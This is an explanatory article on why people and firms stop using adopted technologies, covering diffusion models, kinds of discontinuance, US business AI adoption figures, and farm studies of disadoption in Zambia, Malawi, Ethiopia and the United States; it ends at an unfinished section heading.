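# Discontinuance and reversal of adopted technologies after failures

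## What does it mean to discontinue a technology?

Discontinuance means stopping the use of a technology after adopting it. Examples include a household giving away its bread machine, an airline retiring a type of aircraft, and a country closing its last nuclear power station. Agricultural researchers call it disadoption, and marketing researchers treat it as one form of customer attrition. Researchers have paid much less attention to discontinuance than to adoption. In *Toward a refined conceptualization of IS discontinuance*, Soliman and Rinta-Kahila (2020) searched for studies specifically about giving up information systems and found 55 from 1991 to 2017.

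### Diffusion and the curve of users

Diffusion is the spread of a new idea, practice or device through a group of people, largely by word of mouth. Rogers (2003) described the usual pattern in *Diffusion of Innovations*. A few people adopt at first, more adopt in each following year, and then the pace drops because few people are left to adopt. Plotted against time, the cumulative number of adopters forms a stretched S.

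A cumulative adoption curve can never fall. Someone who bought a bread machine in 2015 and gave it away in 2017 stays in the count. A curve of current users can fall, but it shows only the net effect of people starting and stopping. If 100 people adopt a technology in a year and 90 stop using it, the curve rises by 10, just as it would if 10 people had adopted it and nobody had stopped. In the first case, gross adoption is 100 and net adoption, which is new adopters minus those who stopped over the same period, is 10. Libai, Muller and Peres (2009), in *The Diffusion of Services*, compared the growth of a new service to a leaking bucket.

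Nearly as many people can stop using a technology as start using it over the same period. Iowa State University's *New study shows dynamic shifts in Iowa farmers' conservation practice use* describes a survey of more than 3,200 farmers between 2015 and 2019. Over that period, 192 of them took up cover crops, which farmers sow between cash crops to protect the soil, and 142 stopped. The net gain was only 50 farmers, or 1.9%, although 334 had changed what they did. Nearly 20% of those who used cover crops in one year had stopped by the next. Ng (2018), in *Building an Innovation Discontinuance Model*, recounts a similar pattern in a 1967 study of Wisconsin farmers, in which about as many dropped innovations as newly adopted them in any given year.

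Net acreage figures also hide discontinuance. US farmers added a net 7.9 million acres of no-till, or planting without ploughing, between 2012 and 2017. *Pervasive Disadoption Substantially Offsets New Adoption of Cover Crops and No-Till* (Plastina, Sawadgo and Okonkwo, 2024) reports that the gain would have been 13.1 million acres without disadoption in the counties where no-till area shrank. That correction is probably too small, since it leaves out farmers who abandoned no-till in counties where the total grew.

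A single survey can identify people who have stopped using a technology if it includes a question about past use. In a February 2025 survey of US producers (farmdoc daily, 2025), 55% to 58% of respondents were planting cover crops and another 15% to 18% had planted them only in the past. So between a fifth and a quarter of those who had ever planted cover crops had stopped.

### Kinds of stopping

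Rogers described five stages in a person's response to an innovation: learning of it, forming an opinion, deciding whether to adopt it, putting it to use, and seeking confirmation that the decision was right. He placed discontinuance in the last stage, when people sometimes reverse their decision, and gave two reasons why they do.

Replacement discontinuance is giving up a technology for a better one, as when a driver stops buying road maps because a phone gives directions. Disenchantment discontinuance is giving up a technology because its results disappoint, whether or not anything better exists, as when a family goes back to using a broom because its robot vacuum cleaner keeps getting stuck under the sofa. Parthasarathy and Bhattacherjee (1998), in *Understanding Post-Adoption Behavior in the Context of Online Services*, used these two motives to study people who had dropped an online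 service.

People can abandon a product without abandoning the technology. Soliman and Rinta-Kahila point out that a person who switches from one web browser to another still uses browsers. Libai and colleagues distinguish churn, which is moving to a competitor, from disadoption, which is leaving the whole category. The mix varies a good deal. Most attrition among mobile phone customers was churn, while in the early years of US satellite radio, 63% of attrition was people giving up satellite radio altogether. A failure that ruins one manufacturer may therefore do little to the technology if that manufacturer's customers switch to a competitor.

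Partial discontinuance means keeping a technology but using it less, in fewer places or under more human control. For example, a commuter might start taking the train and keep the car for weekends. Soliman and Rinta-Kahila argue that reduced use should not count as discontinuance, because it is a form of continued use and grouping the two together confuses different decisions. They are right when the aim is to count users, since the commuter still owns and drives a car. But counting users misses reductions in use. If every driver in a town halved their driving, the share of households with a car would stay the same, and only kilometres or hours driven would show the change. A separate label lets researchers record that change without confusing it with quitting.

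A moratorium is a temporary halt, with or without a fixed end date. For example, a school might tell pupils to leave their tablets at home until staff have reviewed how lessons are going. A phase-out is a planned end to a technology's use over a set period, usually required by law, as when a town gives residents ten years to replace their old wood stoves.

Re-adoption is taking up a technology again after abandoning it. Some customers tried early online banking, found it clumsy and left, but Libai and colleagues note that some of them eventually returned once it became easier to use. Work summarised by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2019) suggests that consumers who used a technology more heavily are more willing to return to it, and that willingness grows with time away because the bad experience fades. Those results concern intentions, however, and Soliman and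 Rinta-Kahila cite a meta-analysis that found intentions to be a poor proxy for behaviour.

It is hard to say when someone has quit a technology, because they may return to it. Ng found that researchers had set the cut-off anywhere from several weeks to six months of inactivity, often with little justification, and argued that it should depend on how people normally use the technology. For example, a month of inactivity is more likely to mean that someone has quit a banking app than a snow blower, which normally goes unused in summer.

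### Cancelled, no longer ordered, withdrawn or banned

People say a technology "was abandoned" to describe any of four events, which have very different effects on its use. Suppose a city bus company is considering battery buses.

If a bus operator cancels a plan for new buses before any of them has carried a passenger, it has lost an investment, but nobody has stopped using anything. Strictly, this is a cancellation and not discontinuance. Real cases can be hard to classify. The supermarket chain Lidl gave up a new inventory system based on SAP software after seven years of development and an estimated half a billion euros, and went back to its old systems. Soliman and Rinta-Kahila offer this as an example of discontinuance, but it was closer to a cancellation to the extent that Lidl's staff had never relied on the new system.

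Suppose the company already runs 200 battery buses and decides to buy no more. This is a halt to new orders, and passengers will notice nothing for years because the buses keep running until they wear out. If the company instead takes working buses off the road, it is withdrawing them from existing use, and the number in service drops at once.

A ban differs from all of these because a government or other authority makes the decision, whatever users would prefer. A ban on sales halts new orders but leaves the existing fleet alone, while a ban on use forces withdrawal. A ban may also come after most users have already given up the technology. The last order, the last day of service and the legal prohibition can be decades apart, so someone who dates the end of a technology from one of them may blame an accident for a decline that started before the accident.

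### A simple equation for joining and leaving

A little arithmetic connects these cases. Let S(t) be the share of potential users who use a technology in year t. Let a be the yearly adoption rate among non-users and d the yearly quitting rate among users. Then next year's share is

S(t+1) = S(t)(1 − d) + a(1 − S(t))

The first term is the users who stay, and the second is the non-users who join. The share stops changing when as many people leave as join, or dS = a(1 − S). Solving for S gives the steady state, a/(a + d). Each year the gap between the share and the steady state shrinks to (1 − a − d) times its previous size.

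If 20% of non-users adopt a technology each year (a) and 5% of users quit (d), the steady state is 0.20/0.25, or 80%. Out of every 100 potential users, 80 use the technology. Each year 4 of them quit and 4 of the 20 non-users join, so the number of users stays at 80.

Then a failure frightens people, and a falls from 20% to 5% while d rises from 5% to 20%. In the first year 16 of the 80 users leave and only 1 of the 20 non-users joins, so the share drops to 65%. In the second year 13 leave and just under 2 join, so it drops to about 54%. If nothing else changes, the share moves towards a new steady state of 0.05/0.25, or 20%. If the old rates return after the second year, it climbs back towards 80%.

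| Years after the failure | Share if the new rates last | Share if the old rates return after year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 54% | 54% |
| 3 | 45% | 60% |
| 5 | 34% | 69% |
| 10 | 23% | 77% |

A halt to new orders sets a to zero. If d stays at 5%, a technology that starts at 80% use is still at about 48% ten years later. A ban on use, if everyone obeys it, sets d to 100% and ends use within a year.

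To measure both rates, researchers have to follow the same people over time. Vrain, Wilson and Andrews (2022), in *The discontinuance of low carbon digital products and services*, did so with a UK survey in 2019 and again in 2020, covering 16 innovations such as car clubs, meal kits and smart heating. Over some 15 months, 168 of 350 adopters stopped (48%) and 22 of 645 non-adopters started (about 3%). In the equation, those rates would imply a steady state of only about 7%. This gives an idea of how low use of a technology can settle when many people try it and few stay, but it is not a forecast for Britain. The researchers recruited by quota to get enough adopters of each innovation, and the 16 differ widely, with services losing users more readily than products.

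The equation is a stripped-down relative of the one Libai and colleagues used:

dN/dt = p(m − N) + q(1 − δ)(N/m)(m − N) − δN

Here N is the number of users, m the number of people who might ever try the service, p the strength of outside influences such as advertising, q the strength of word of mouth, and δ the quitting rate. Dropping the word-of-mouth term and dividing by m gives the equation above in continuous time, with p in place of a and δ in place of d.

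Their version also shows that fitting an ordinary S-curve to the total number of users, while ignoring those who leave, can underestimate the potential market. They put the yearly quitting rate at 8% for US mobile phones, 16% for online banking and 16.5% for cable television, although the banking and cable figures come from industry reports on attrition and may include customers who only changed supplier. For online banking, the ordinary curve gave a potential market of 42.9 million people, and allowing for those who left raised it to 55.3 million. The ordinary estimate was lower because the total levels off when joining and leaving balance, which happens below the number of people willing to try the service.

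The simple equation has limitations. With a fixed, growth is fastest at the start, so the equation cannot produce the slow start of an S-curve. It also assumes that people who quit in anger are no harder to win over than people who have never tried the technology. Libai and colleagues made the same assumption because they lacked evidence, and partly because assuming that quitters never return would leave any service with no users in the long run. The smooth recovery in the table also depends on a and d returning to their old values however far the share has fallen. That may not happen where there is a tipping point and people join mainly because others already have.

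### Slower growth, a dip or a reversal

Whether a failure reduces the use of a technology depends on how widespread the technology already was. If only 10% of potential users have adopted it and the bad rates apply (a = 5% and d = 20%), then in the next year 4.5 of every 100 potential users join and 2 leave, so the share rises to 12.5%. Under the old rates it would have reached 27.5%. The failure worsened the rates as much as in the earlier example, but here it only slowed growth, because 10% is still below the new steady state of 20%. A rising total is therefore weak evidence that a failure did no harm.

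A temporary dip is a fall in the share that ends because the rates recover. In a lasting reversal, the rates stay bad and the share settles at a lower level. The two columns of the table are identical for the first two years after the failure, so the totals can't be used to distinguish a dip from a reversal during that time. The difference is in the flows, meaning whether new users have started arriving again and existing users have stopped leaving.

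Business use of AI in the United States is a current example of the difficulty. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported from Census Bureau data that use among firms with more than 250 employees fell from 13.5% in June 2025 to 12% in August. Some commentators were already talking of an "AI winter". But Allen (2026) found in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the adoption rate across firms of all sizes grew by 68% in the year to September, so the fall was at most a dip among larger companies. The same series can't be followed past November 2025, when the bureau broadened its question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

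On the new question, the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share also depends on how firms are counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) gives 18% of firms for the winter of 2025–26, but 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. These figures don't show how many firms had tried AI and given it up.

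## Do users leave because a technology disappoints or because something better arrives?

Agricultural advisers in the 1960s had a practical reason to ask why farmers stopped using what they had recommended. Switching to a better seed was no cause for concern, but a farmer who went back to the old seed had undone the advisers' work and might put the neighbours off too. *Discontinuance of Innovations by Farmers in Minas Gerais, Brazil* (Jorissen, 1969) credits the point about neighbours to Leuthold's 1967 dissertation on Wisconsin farmers. Jorissen knew of some 1,700 studies of how innovations spread, and only about eight of them focused on discontinuance.

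Jorissen called leaving a technology for a better one replacement, and leaving it out of disappointment disenchantment. Ng traces the two terms to Rogers and Shoemaker in 1971, but Jorissen used them in a 1969 thesis whose committee Rogers chaired. Jorissen's disenchanted farmers were disappointed and returned to the old way of doing things. In Rogers's later work, as Ng reports it, dissatisfaction with the innovation's performance is enough to count as disenchantment, whatever the person does next. So someone who gets fed up with one online service and joins another is a replacer by the older definition, but fits both categories by the newer one.

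### Do late adopters quit more often?

Rogers sorted people by how early they adopt, from innovators through the early and late majority to laggards, the last 16%. Several of the farm studies that Jorissen reviewed found that the later groups dropped practices more often. Bishop and Coughenour studied 79 Ohio farmers and ten farming practices between 1957 and 1963. Innovators and early adopters dropped 14% of the practices they had used, the early majority 27%, the late majority 34% and laggards 49% (Ng gives 40% for laggards). Johnson and van den Ban interviewed a group of Wisconsin farmers about seven practices in 1951 and again in 1956. The more innovative farmers took up an average of 0.72 practices and dropped 0.77, while the less innovative took up 0.57 and dropped 1.22.

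The steepest gradient comes from Mississippi, where Silverman and Bailey studied 107 farmers and 12 practices over three years.

| Practices in use in 1954 | Farmers | Average number dropped by 1957 | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–11 | 14 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 7–8 | 25 | 1.1 | 15% |
| 5–6 | 34 | 0.9 | 16% |
| 3–4 | 21 | 0.8 | 23% |
| 1–2 | 13 | 0.8 | 53% |

Jorissen labelled the top row innovators and the bottom row laggards, although the rows group farmers by how many practices they used, not by when they adopted them. In every group below the top row, farmers dropped about one practice each. The share of practices dropped rises mainly because some groups had fewer practices to begin with. Dropping 0.8 out of 3.5 is 23%, while dropping 0.8 out of 1.5 is 53%. A new practice was more likely to be dropped on a farm that had few of them, but that is weak evidence that the farmer tended to give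 up on practices.

The Colombian village of Saucío was an exception to the pattern. Deutschmann and Havens studied 71 farmers there and found that three-quarters of those who gave up a new potato variety were innovators, early adopters or members of the early majority. In Rogers's scheme, those groups make up only half of all adopters.

Jorissen's own sample was much larger, with 1,307 farmers in 20 Brazilian communities. In 1966, interviewers asked each farmer about 10 to 12 practices suited to the area, and Jorissen calculated a quitting rate by dividing the number dropped by the number adopted. Farmers who had adopted earlier had lower quitting rates (a correlation of −0.42), as did those who made more use of radio, television and cinema (−0.40). Eight characteristics together accounted for a third of the variation in quitting rates. Part of the first correlation may come from the arithmetic,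 because a farmer who has adopted few practices scores low on early adoption and also has a small number to divide by.

A bigger problem is that Jorissen never asked the farmers why they had stopped. He presumed that a high quitting rate meant disenchantment and a low rate meant replacement. By that rule, a farmer who adopted only fertilizer and then ran out of money to buy it would count as disenchanted. Money did matter in some places. In the poorer of two Saskatchewan communities that Leuthold studied, farmers with more land discontinued less (−0.29), while in the other, farm size made no difference. The farm studies therefore support the claim that late adopters often quit at higher rates, but they offer little evidence on whether disappointment was the reason.

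### Who drops an online service?

For *Understanding Post-Adoption Behavior in the Context of Online Services*, Parthasarathy and Bhattacherjee surveyed current and former users by post and tested 11 hypotheses about who leaves and why. The two groups differed in their circumstances at the time of adoption: whether media or acquaintances had influenced them, how useful the service seemed, how well it suited them, how much they used it, and whether they used complementary products. Ng notes that ease of use was not a significant predictor.

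Among those who had left, later adopters were more likely to have left because they were disenchanted than because they had found a replacement. Disenchanted users had also relied more on what other people told them and had used the service less. Parthasarathy and Bhattacherjee's explanation, according to Ng, is that early adopters weigh costs and benefits for themselves, while later ones pick up inflated expectations from friends and often lack the skills to get much out of the service. That is plausible, but people may use a service little because it has already disappointed them, rather than being disappointed because they never learned to use it properly.

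Early adopters can leave in large numbers too. Vrain and colleagues followed 16 low-carbon innovations in Britain, all near the start of their spread, so nearly all the users were early adopters. Almost half had stopped by the second survey. Those who stopped were more likely than those who continued to have found that the innovation worked less well than they had expected. They also had less encouragement from other people, knew fewer users, and had more often seen their finances worsen. The researchers found no significant effect from Covid-19, even though the second survey took place in late 2020.

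Services lost more users than products did, as Vrain and colleagues had expected. Their reason was sunk costs, meaning money or effort already spent. Someone who has paid for an electric bike wants to get some use out of it, whereas someone who pays for each car-club trip can just stop booking.

### Reasons that fit neither motive

A family may stop using a reading program because the youngest child can now read. The program hasn't disappointed them, and they don't need a better one. Kielmeyer (2003), in *Discontinuance of Innovations*, called this completion discontinuance. Kielmeyer surveyed 299 users of an educational product for home-schooling families by post and found six factors that predicted whether users continued, gave up or finished, including the number of primary-school-age children in the family, the product's advantage over alternatives, and what the users' acquaintances did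 and thought. The study merged replacement and disenchantment into one category, retraction.

People also stop using a technology without deciding to. According to Ng, Cho in 2008 used the term "indifferent discontinuance" for neglecting a technology without any problem or dissatisfaction, and suggested that it might be the most common kind of discontinuance. An earlier survey of 1,100 US adults, also cited by Ng, found that people gave up services because they were short of time, their family situation had changed, they had lost interest or something new had caught their attention.

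Soliman and Rinta-Kahila reviewed 55 studies of information systems and identified five forms of discontinuance, classified mainly by when it happens and what follows.

| Form | When it happens | Example from the review |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | After hearing of a system, before using it | Construction staff doubt that design software will help them |
| Regressive discontinuance | Soon after first use | Medical representatives who overrate their computer skills adopt quickly and drop out quickly |
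| Quitting | After long use, with no plan to return | A user deletes a Facebook account for good |
| Temporary discontinuance | During long use, with a plan to return | Hotel guests put their devices away on holiday |
| Replacement | When another system takes over | Students swap email for Google Docs in group projects |

Soliman and Rinta-Kahila include rejection for completeness, although someone who rejects a system never adopted it. Of the other four forms, only replacement matches one of the older motives, while disappointment can lead to any of them. The timing can suggest why someone left. A person who leaves in the first weeks probably expected something different, while one who leaves after five contented years has usually seen a change in the system, their own needs or their surroundings. More than half of the 55 studies dealt with quitting after long use, and only three with early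 departures.

When an organisation replaces a system because it falls short, the same decision involves both disenchantment and replacement. Recker (2016), in *Reasoning about Discontinuance of Information System Use*, summarises research by Furneaux and Wade on how organisations decide to replace systems. Organisations were more likely to intend to replace a system if it couldn't do what they needed, had limited support, or had few technical connections to other systems. Money already invested in the old system did not significantly weaken this intention, contrary to what Furneaux and Wade had expected. Limited support can lead to replacement without disenchantment, since a firm may have to give up accounting software it is happy with because the supplier will no longer repair it. Furneaux and Wade measured intentions, though, so some of the planned replacements may never have happened.

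### Why the two motives are hard to separate

A simple comparison shows why people often have no single reason for leaving. Let u be the value a user gets from a technology, v the value of the best alternative (which may be doing without), and c the cost of switching. The user leaves when

v − c > u

Suppose a meal kit is worth 10 to a household, and switching to the local supermarket is worth 8, minus 1 for the trouble of changing habits. The household keeps the kit, because 7 is less than 10. If the recipes get duller and the kit's value falls to 8, the household still keeps it, because 7 is less than 8. If the recipes stay good but the supermarket starts delivering, which raises its value to 10, the household also keeps the kit, because 9 is less than 10. If both changes happen, the household cancels, because switching is now worth 9 and the kit only 8. Neither change would have been enough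 alone, so a survey question that asks for the main reason has no right answer.

Many surveys ask this question. Ng criticises several studies, including Parthasarathy and Bhattacherjee's, for recording only each person's main reason. Ng also argues that disenchantment has become a catch-all for complaints as different as privacy worries, lack of time and dull content. Parthasarathy and Bhattacherjee accepted that a disenchanted user might well quit one service and then join another.

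A substitute seems able to cause disenchantment, although Ng argues that disenchantment can lead to replacement but that the reverse makes no sense. People who are content with a web browser may find it too slow after trying a faster one on a friend's computer. If they switch and tell a researcher that the old browser was too slow, the answer sounds like disenchantment, even though the browser is as fast as ever and they would have kept using it if they hadn't tried the new one. Disappointment is the gap between what people expect and what they get, and a substitute can widen that gap by raising expectations.

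Recker adds that being unhappy with a system is different from wanting to stop using it. Employees may think a planning tool is poor and still prefer it to no tool. In the comparison above, u has fallen but v is still lower. A count of people who left would miss these dissatisfied users, who may leave together when a decent alternative appears.

Users may also misremember the technology they abandoned. Surveys usually reach them after they have stopped using it, and someone who has paid to switch has a reason to remember the old technology as worse than it was. Vrain and colleagues reduced this problem by questioning the same people twice, which gave them a record of what users thought before they left. But the surveys were more than a year apart, and much could have happened in between. Better evidence comes from comparing places where a technology failed in the same way but people had different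 alternatives. If users leave only where they have an alternative, disappointment alone did not cause them to leave.

### Who comes back?

Whether users return should depend on why they left. People who left for something better have little reason to go back unless the substitute gets worse, becomes more expensive or disappears. A small improvement in the old technology won't be enough, because it has to be enough better than the substitute to justify switching again. New users will also tend to go straight to the substitute. Disappointed users might return if someone fixes the fault, and those who no longer needed the technology might return if the need comes back, as when a second child starts learning to read.

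Early online banking offers some evidence that disappointed users can return. InternetNews' *Study Finds High Churn Among Online Banking Customers* describes a survey by the research firm Cyber Dialogue, which estimated that 3.1 million US adults had given up online banking while 6.3 million were using it. More than half of those who left found it too complicated or were unhappy with the customer service. Both problems could be fixed, but only 35% of former users were inclined to try again. ClickZ's *3 Million Users Take Their Banking Offline* reports that the survey covered 1,000 internet users and 1,000 non-users. Only some of them had ever banked online, so the 35% comes from a much smaller group.

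In the studies of work and education that Soliman and Rinta-Kahila reviewed, people were generally willing to return to a system once someone had dealt with problems such as poor support or the system being unavailable. They may have had little choice, since the organisation usually decides whether to keep a system.

Ng analysed 28,404 Twitter accounts and surveyed 419 users, and found that people who took breaks usually did so because of information overload. Those who left permanently tended to do so because they saw shortcomings in Twitter or had found a replacement. Ng also describes a study of the Chinese platform Weibo, which similarly found that users who were short of time tended to come back, while those who disliked its functions or content tended to stay away.

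## Why do farmers give up improved seeds, fertilizer and conservation practices?

Some of the best measurements of discontinuance come from farming. Survey teams return to the same households every few years, and the US agricultural census counts the acres under a given practice in each county. Farmers choose again every season, so a household that planted hybrid seed last year and local seed this year has clearly stopped, at least for now. Researchers in the 1960s mostly had to guess at farmers' motives, but newer studies include data on yields, rainfall, soils and distance to suppliers that can help explain them.

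### Did 95% of Zambia's minimum-tillage farmers stop?

Since the 1980s, donors and the Zambian government have promoted conservation farming in seven of the country's nine provinces. Farmers who follow the whole package disturb no more than 15% of a field, leave crop residues on the ground, rotate cereals with legumes and prepare the land in the dry season. Many dig planting basins, small permanent holes that hold water around the seed.

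Arslan, McCarthy and colleagues (2013), in *Adoption and Intensity of Adoption of Conservation Farming Practices in Zambia*, followed 4,187 households through national surveys in 2004 and 2008. They counted a household as a user if its main tillage method on at least one field was planting basins or zero tillage, whether or not it followed the rest of the conservation farming package. The share of users nationally fell from 13% to 5%.

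| Definition of use | Users in 2004 | No longer using in 2008 | Non-users in 2004 | Using in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basins or zero tillage, all Zambia | 524 | 505 (96%) | 3,663 | 165 (5%) |
| Basins or zero tillage, Eastern Province | 76 | 67 (88%) | 847 | 122 (14%) |
| Basins, zero tillage or hand hoe, all Zambia | 2,574 | 1,095 (43%) | 1,613 | 424 (26%) |

In the first row, households that had not used the practice in 2004 were slightly more likely to be using it in 2008 (4.5%) than households that had (3.6%). This is surprising because former users already know how to dig basins and presumably have suitable land. Either the households recorded in 2004 had little attachment to the practice, or many of the records were wrong.

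Some records were probably wrong. In Northern Province, use apparently fell from 42% to 1%. Many farmers there practise *chitemene*, an old form of shifting cultivation, and interviewers may have recorded it as zero tillage. Arslan and colleagues reclassified the households that reported *chitemene* in 2008, which lowered the province's 2004 figure to 26% and the national quitting rate to 95%. The remaining fall from 26% to 1% still looks suspicious, because the correction misses any household that practised *chitemene* in 2004 but had stopped by 2008.

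The third row allows for the possibility that interviewers wrote "hand hoe" for people who dug basins with one. Its quitting rate is much lower, but it isn't a better estimate for conservation farming because it mostly counts ordinary hoe farming. The data from Eastern Province are more useful, because *chitemene* is mainly a northern practice. There, 88% of users stopped, though this is based on only 76 households. Use in the province still rose from 8% to 14% because 122 other households had started. It seems safe to conclude that a large majority of Zambia's recorded users stopped, but the true figure may not have been 95%.

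### Losing acres in the United States

American farmers have also given up a good deal of conservation farming, though much more slowly. Plastina and colleagues' county estimates, which the first section used for no-till, also include cover crops and a second five-year period. The table below shows areas in millions of acres, and its last column divides the losses by the approximate national area at the start of each period.

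| Practice and period | Net gain | Lost in counties where area fell | Gain without those losses | Losses as share of starting area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover crops, 2012–2017 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 9% |
| Cover crops, 2017–2022 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 15% |
| No-till, 2012–2017 | 7.9 | 5.2 | 13.1 | 5% |
| No-till, 2017–2022 | 0.7 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 10% |

No-till almost stopped growing after 2017, and most of the slowdown came from discontinuance. Counties where no-till area was rising added 11.1 million acres, only 2 million fewer than in the previous period, while losses in other counties doubled. Some of the lost acres may have left crop production, since total US cropland shrank by 14.2 million acres between 2017 and 2022. The USDA Economic Research Service (2025) found that no-till had slowed for some crops while no-till and reduced tillage combined kept growing, which suggests that some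 of the discontinuance was partial, with farmers moving to reduced tillage rather than back to full ploughing.

Farmers may also use a practice in some years and skip it in others. Much of the land under cover crops has them in only one or two years out of four. A farmer who grows corn for silage, for example, harvests early enough to sow a cover crop afterwards, but may not have time after the next year's crop. Because the losses accelerated, Plastina and colleagues doubt that this alternation explains them. Also, if farmers alternate independently, those who skip a year should be roughly offset by others in the same county who resume. But a wet autumn could make a whole county skip cover crops in a census year, and two censuses five years apart can't show whether that happened.

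In the Iowa survey of individual farmers from 2015 to 2019, about 13% of no-till users stopped within a year, compared with nearly 20% of cover-crop users, and no-till gained a net 26 farmers. Kentucky State University's *Research tracks how farmers' use of cover crops and no-till changes* reports that farmers in that study tried a practice, paused and sometimes restarted. The Iowa Nutrient Research Center reports that cover-crop use was often inconsistent in a separate panel of 519 farmers surveyed in 2014, 2016 and 2018.

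The USDA Economic Research Service reached a similar result using four national and state sources, including farmers' own crop reports and an Indiana survey in which observers inspected fields from the road. Cover crop use grew overall, but in most of the sources a significant share of fields and farms had cut back or quit.

To compare these rates with Zambia's, suppose that nobody who quits starts again. If 20% of users quit each year, 41% are still using the practice after four years. For only 3.6% to remain, as in the Zambian survey, 56% would have to quit each year. The conditions under which Zambian farmers started may help explain this large difference.

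### When the subsidy ends

The first Zambian survey asked about the 2002–03 season. Arslan and colleagues cite Haggblade and Tembo's finding that about 80% of conservation farmers that season were following the practice as a condition of receiving subsidised seed and fertilizer. Other research they cite found that half of farmers gave up conservation farming once they no longer qualified for such incentives.

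The logic is simple. Let b be the value of the extra crop a farmer gets from a practice, k its cost and s the subsidy. The farmer takes it up if

b + s > k

When a subsidy ends, only farmers whose benefit from the practice exceeds its cost have a reason to continue. If the practice costs 10 and the subsidy is 6, farmers whose benefit is between 4 and 10 will join and later leave. Short subsidies are meant to prevent this by increasing the benefit, as farmers learn the technique and their soil improves. But Arslan and colleagues report that the benefits of conservation agriculture usually take around four years to appear, and in some places they can take up to ten, according to other research. Iowa's conservation programmes typically support a farmer for one to three years, so the payments may end before the practice starts to pay for itself.

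In Malawi, free inputs ran out even sooner. Chinseu, Dougill and Stringer (2019), in *Why do smallholder farmers dis-adopt conservation agriculture?*, surveyed 300 farmers and held eight group discussions. In the first year, 64% of the farmers received inputs such as fertilizer, herbicide and hybrid seed. From the second year only 13% did, mostly "lead farmers" who ran demonstrations for their neighbours. About 22% said in the survey that they had started in order to improve soil fertility, but the discussions suggested that many had really wanted the promised fertilizer. The study explains why farmers quit but can't show how many did, because the researchers recruited equal numbers of current and former users. They agreed to this after organisations promoting conservation agriculture worried that research on quitting would put off their donors.

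Those organisations also have reasons to overstate adoption. Ngoma, Angelsen and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adoption and Impacts of Conservation Agriculture in Eastern and Southern Africa*, warn that some farmers make a token effort at the practice on a small plot while a project is handing out vouchers, then return to ordinary tillage and wait for the next project. Some organisations define adoption generously to impress funders. A later survey would count these farmers as having quit, although they had hardly adopted the practice.

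New Rice for Africa, or NERICA, is a family of high-yielding rice varieties that governments introduced across sub-Saharan Africa. *Agricultural Technology Disadoption* (Odeniyi, Robinson and Srinivasan, 2018) reports that more than half of adopters in Uganda and Benin abandoned NERICA after two years. At least 29% would have quit each year, again assuming nobody restarted. The two-year figure appears without a source in a conference abstract about Nigeria, so it deserves less confidence than the panel results. In Nigeria, the government had covered up to 100% of the cost of seed, chemicals and fertilizer, and NERICA became less profitable when the government withdrew these subsidies.

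When a project closes, farmers usually lose visits from advisers and a nearby source of supplies as well as payments. Arslan and colleagues found that Zambian households were more likely to use minimum tillage where more of their neighbours had received advice about it, but FAO's *Emerging Evidence from Zambia* notes that the surveys could not separate the effect of the advice from that of the subsidised inputs that sometimes came with it. The end of subsidies is still the best-supported explanation for mass quitting in the African projects, because it accounts for the timing and the scale.

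American farmers faced a milder version of the same problem. Some programmes that share the cost of cover crops did not raise their payments as seed became more expensive, so farmers had to pay more themselves. Crop prices also rose, so farmers lost more money if a cover crop reduced the following harvest, as it did in several studies cited by Plastina and colleagues. These changes are consistent with the faster losses after 2017, although the county data can't show how much each contributed.

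### Labour, soil and weather

Ploughing kills weeds, so farmers who stop ploughing have to get rid of them some other way, by hand if they have no herbicide. In Honduras, farmers gave up a rotation of maize and legumes at a rate of 10% a year after new weeds made it more laborious, according to research cited in Hassen's *Disadoption, Substitutability, and Complementarity of Agricultural Technologies* (2015). Weeds were also the main complaint about no-till in Malawi. Ngoma and colleagues therefore expect planting basins to suit places where labour is cheap, and tractor-drawn equipment to suit places where wages are high and credit is affordable. But the evidence on labour is mixed, since the number of adults in a household in Zambia made no clear difference to whether it used basins or zero tillage.

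Even herbicide may solve the weed problem only for a time. When US companies introduced soybeans that could survive the herbicide glyphosate, farmers could spray their fields instead of tilling them. This made no-till practical, and it spread. Weeds such as waterhemp then evolved resistance to glyphosate, and Illinois Extension (2025) reports that this forced farmers to till more intensively.

Farmers may also give up a practice because it suits their land poorly. Odeniyi and colleagues report that the Nigerian government distributed NERICA nationwide, including to places with low and unreliable rainfall, where drought caused heavy losses. In Zambia, farmers were more likely to use basins or zero tillage in districts where rainfall varied more, which makes sense because these techniques help soil hold water. In Iowa, the watershed that includes the steep and easily eroded Loess Hills had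 the smallest shift away from no-till.

Hassen's data cover 1,344 plots belonging to 597 households in southern Tigray, Ethiopia. In 2013, farmers were using chemical fertilizer on about 53% of plots and had abandoned it on another 32%. They were using improved seed on 38% and had abandoned it on another 18%. So farmers had given up fertilizer on roughly 38% of the plots where they had ever used it, and improved seed on roughly 32%. Hassen surveyed the farmers only once and asked about the past, so these are not yearly quitting rates.

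Of the farmers who had dropped fertilizer, 75% blamed poor harvests in dry seasons. Without enough moisture, fertilizer can "burn" a crop and kill the seedlings. The risk is greater on the acidic red and sandy soils that made up three-quarters of the plots, yet advisers had recommended the same fertilizer everywhere without testing the soil. Farmers were less likely to give up fertilizer on black or brown soil, which holds more water, and on plots that were flat, irrigated or close to home.

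Farmers had dropped fertilizer on only 2% of plots that also received manure, compared with 42% of plots without manure. Part of that gap arises because farmers who spread manure were less likely to use fertilizer at all, but among plots where farmers had ever used fertilizer, the figures are still about 5% and 42%. Manure helps soil hold water, so it may have protected the crop. Households with livestock may also have been richer or better at farming, although Hassen's statistical model allowed for some of these differences and still found a link.

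Unreliable supplies make all these problems worse. Farmers in Malawi told Chinseu and colleagues that weeds survived their herbicide, and some suspected that dealers had sold them expired or fake products. Others said the herbicide killed the pumpkins grown between the maize plants, which families relied on when food was short. Advice was also inconsistent. *An Empirically Derived Conceptual Framework to Assess Dis-Adoption of Conservation Agriculture* (Chinseu, Stringer and Dougill, 2019) describes one government department promoting no-till while another promoted ploughs through a tractor-hire scheme.

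### Why Kenyan farmers move in and out of hybrid maize

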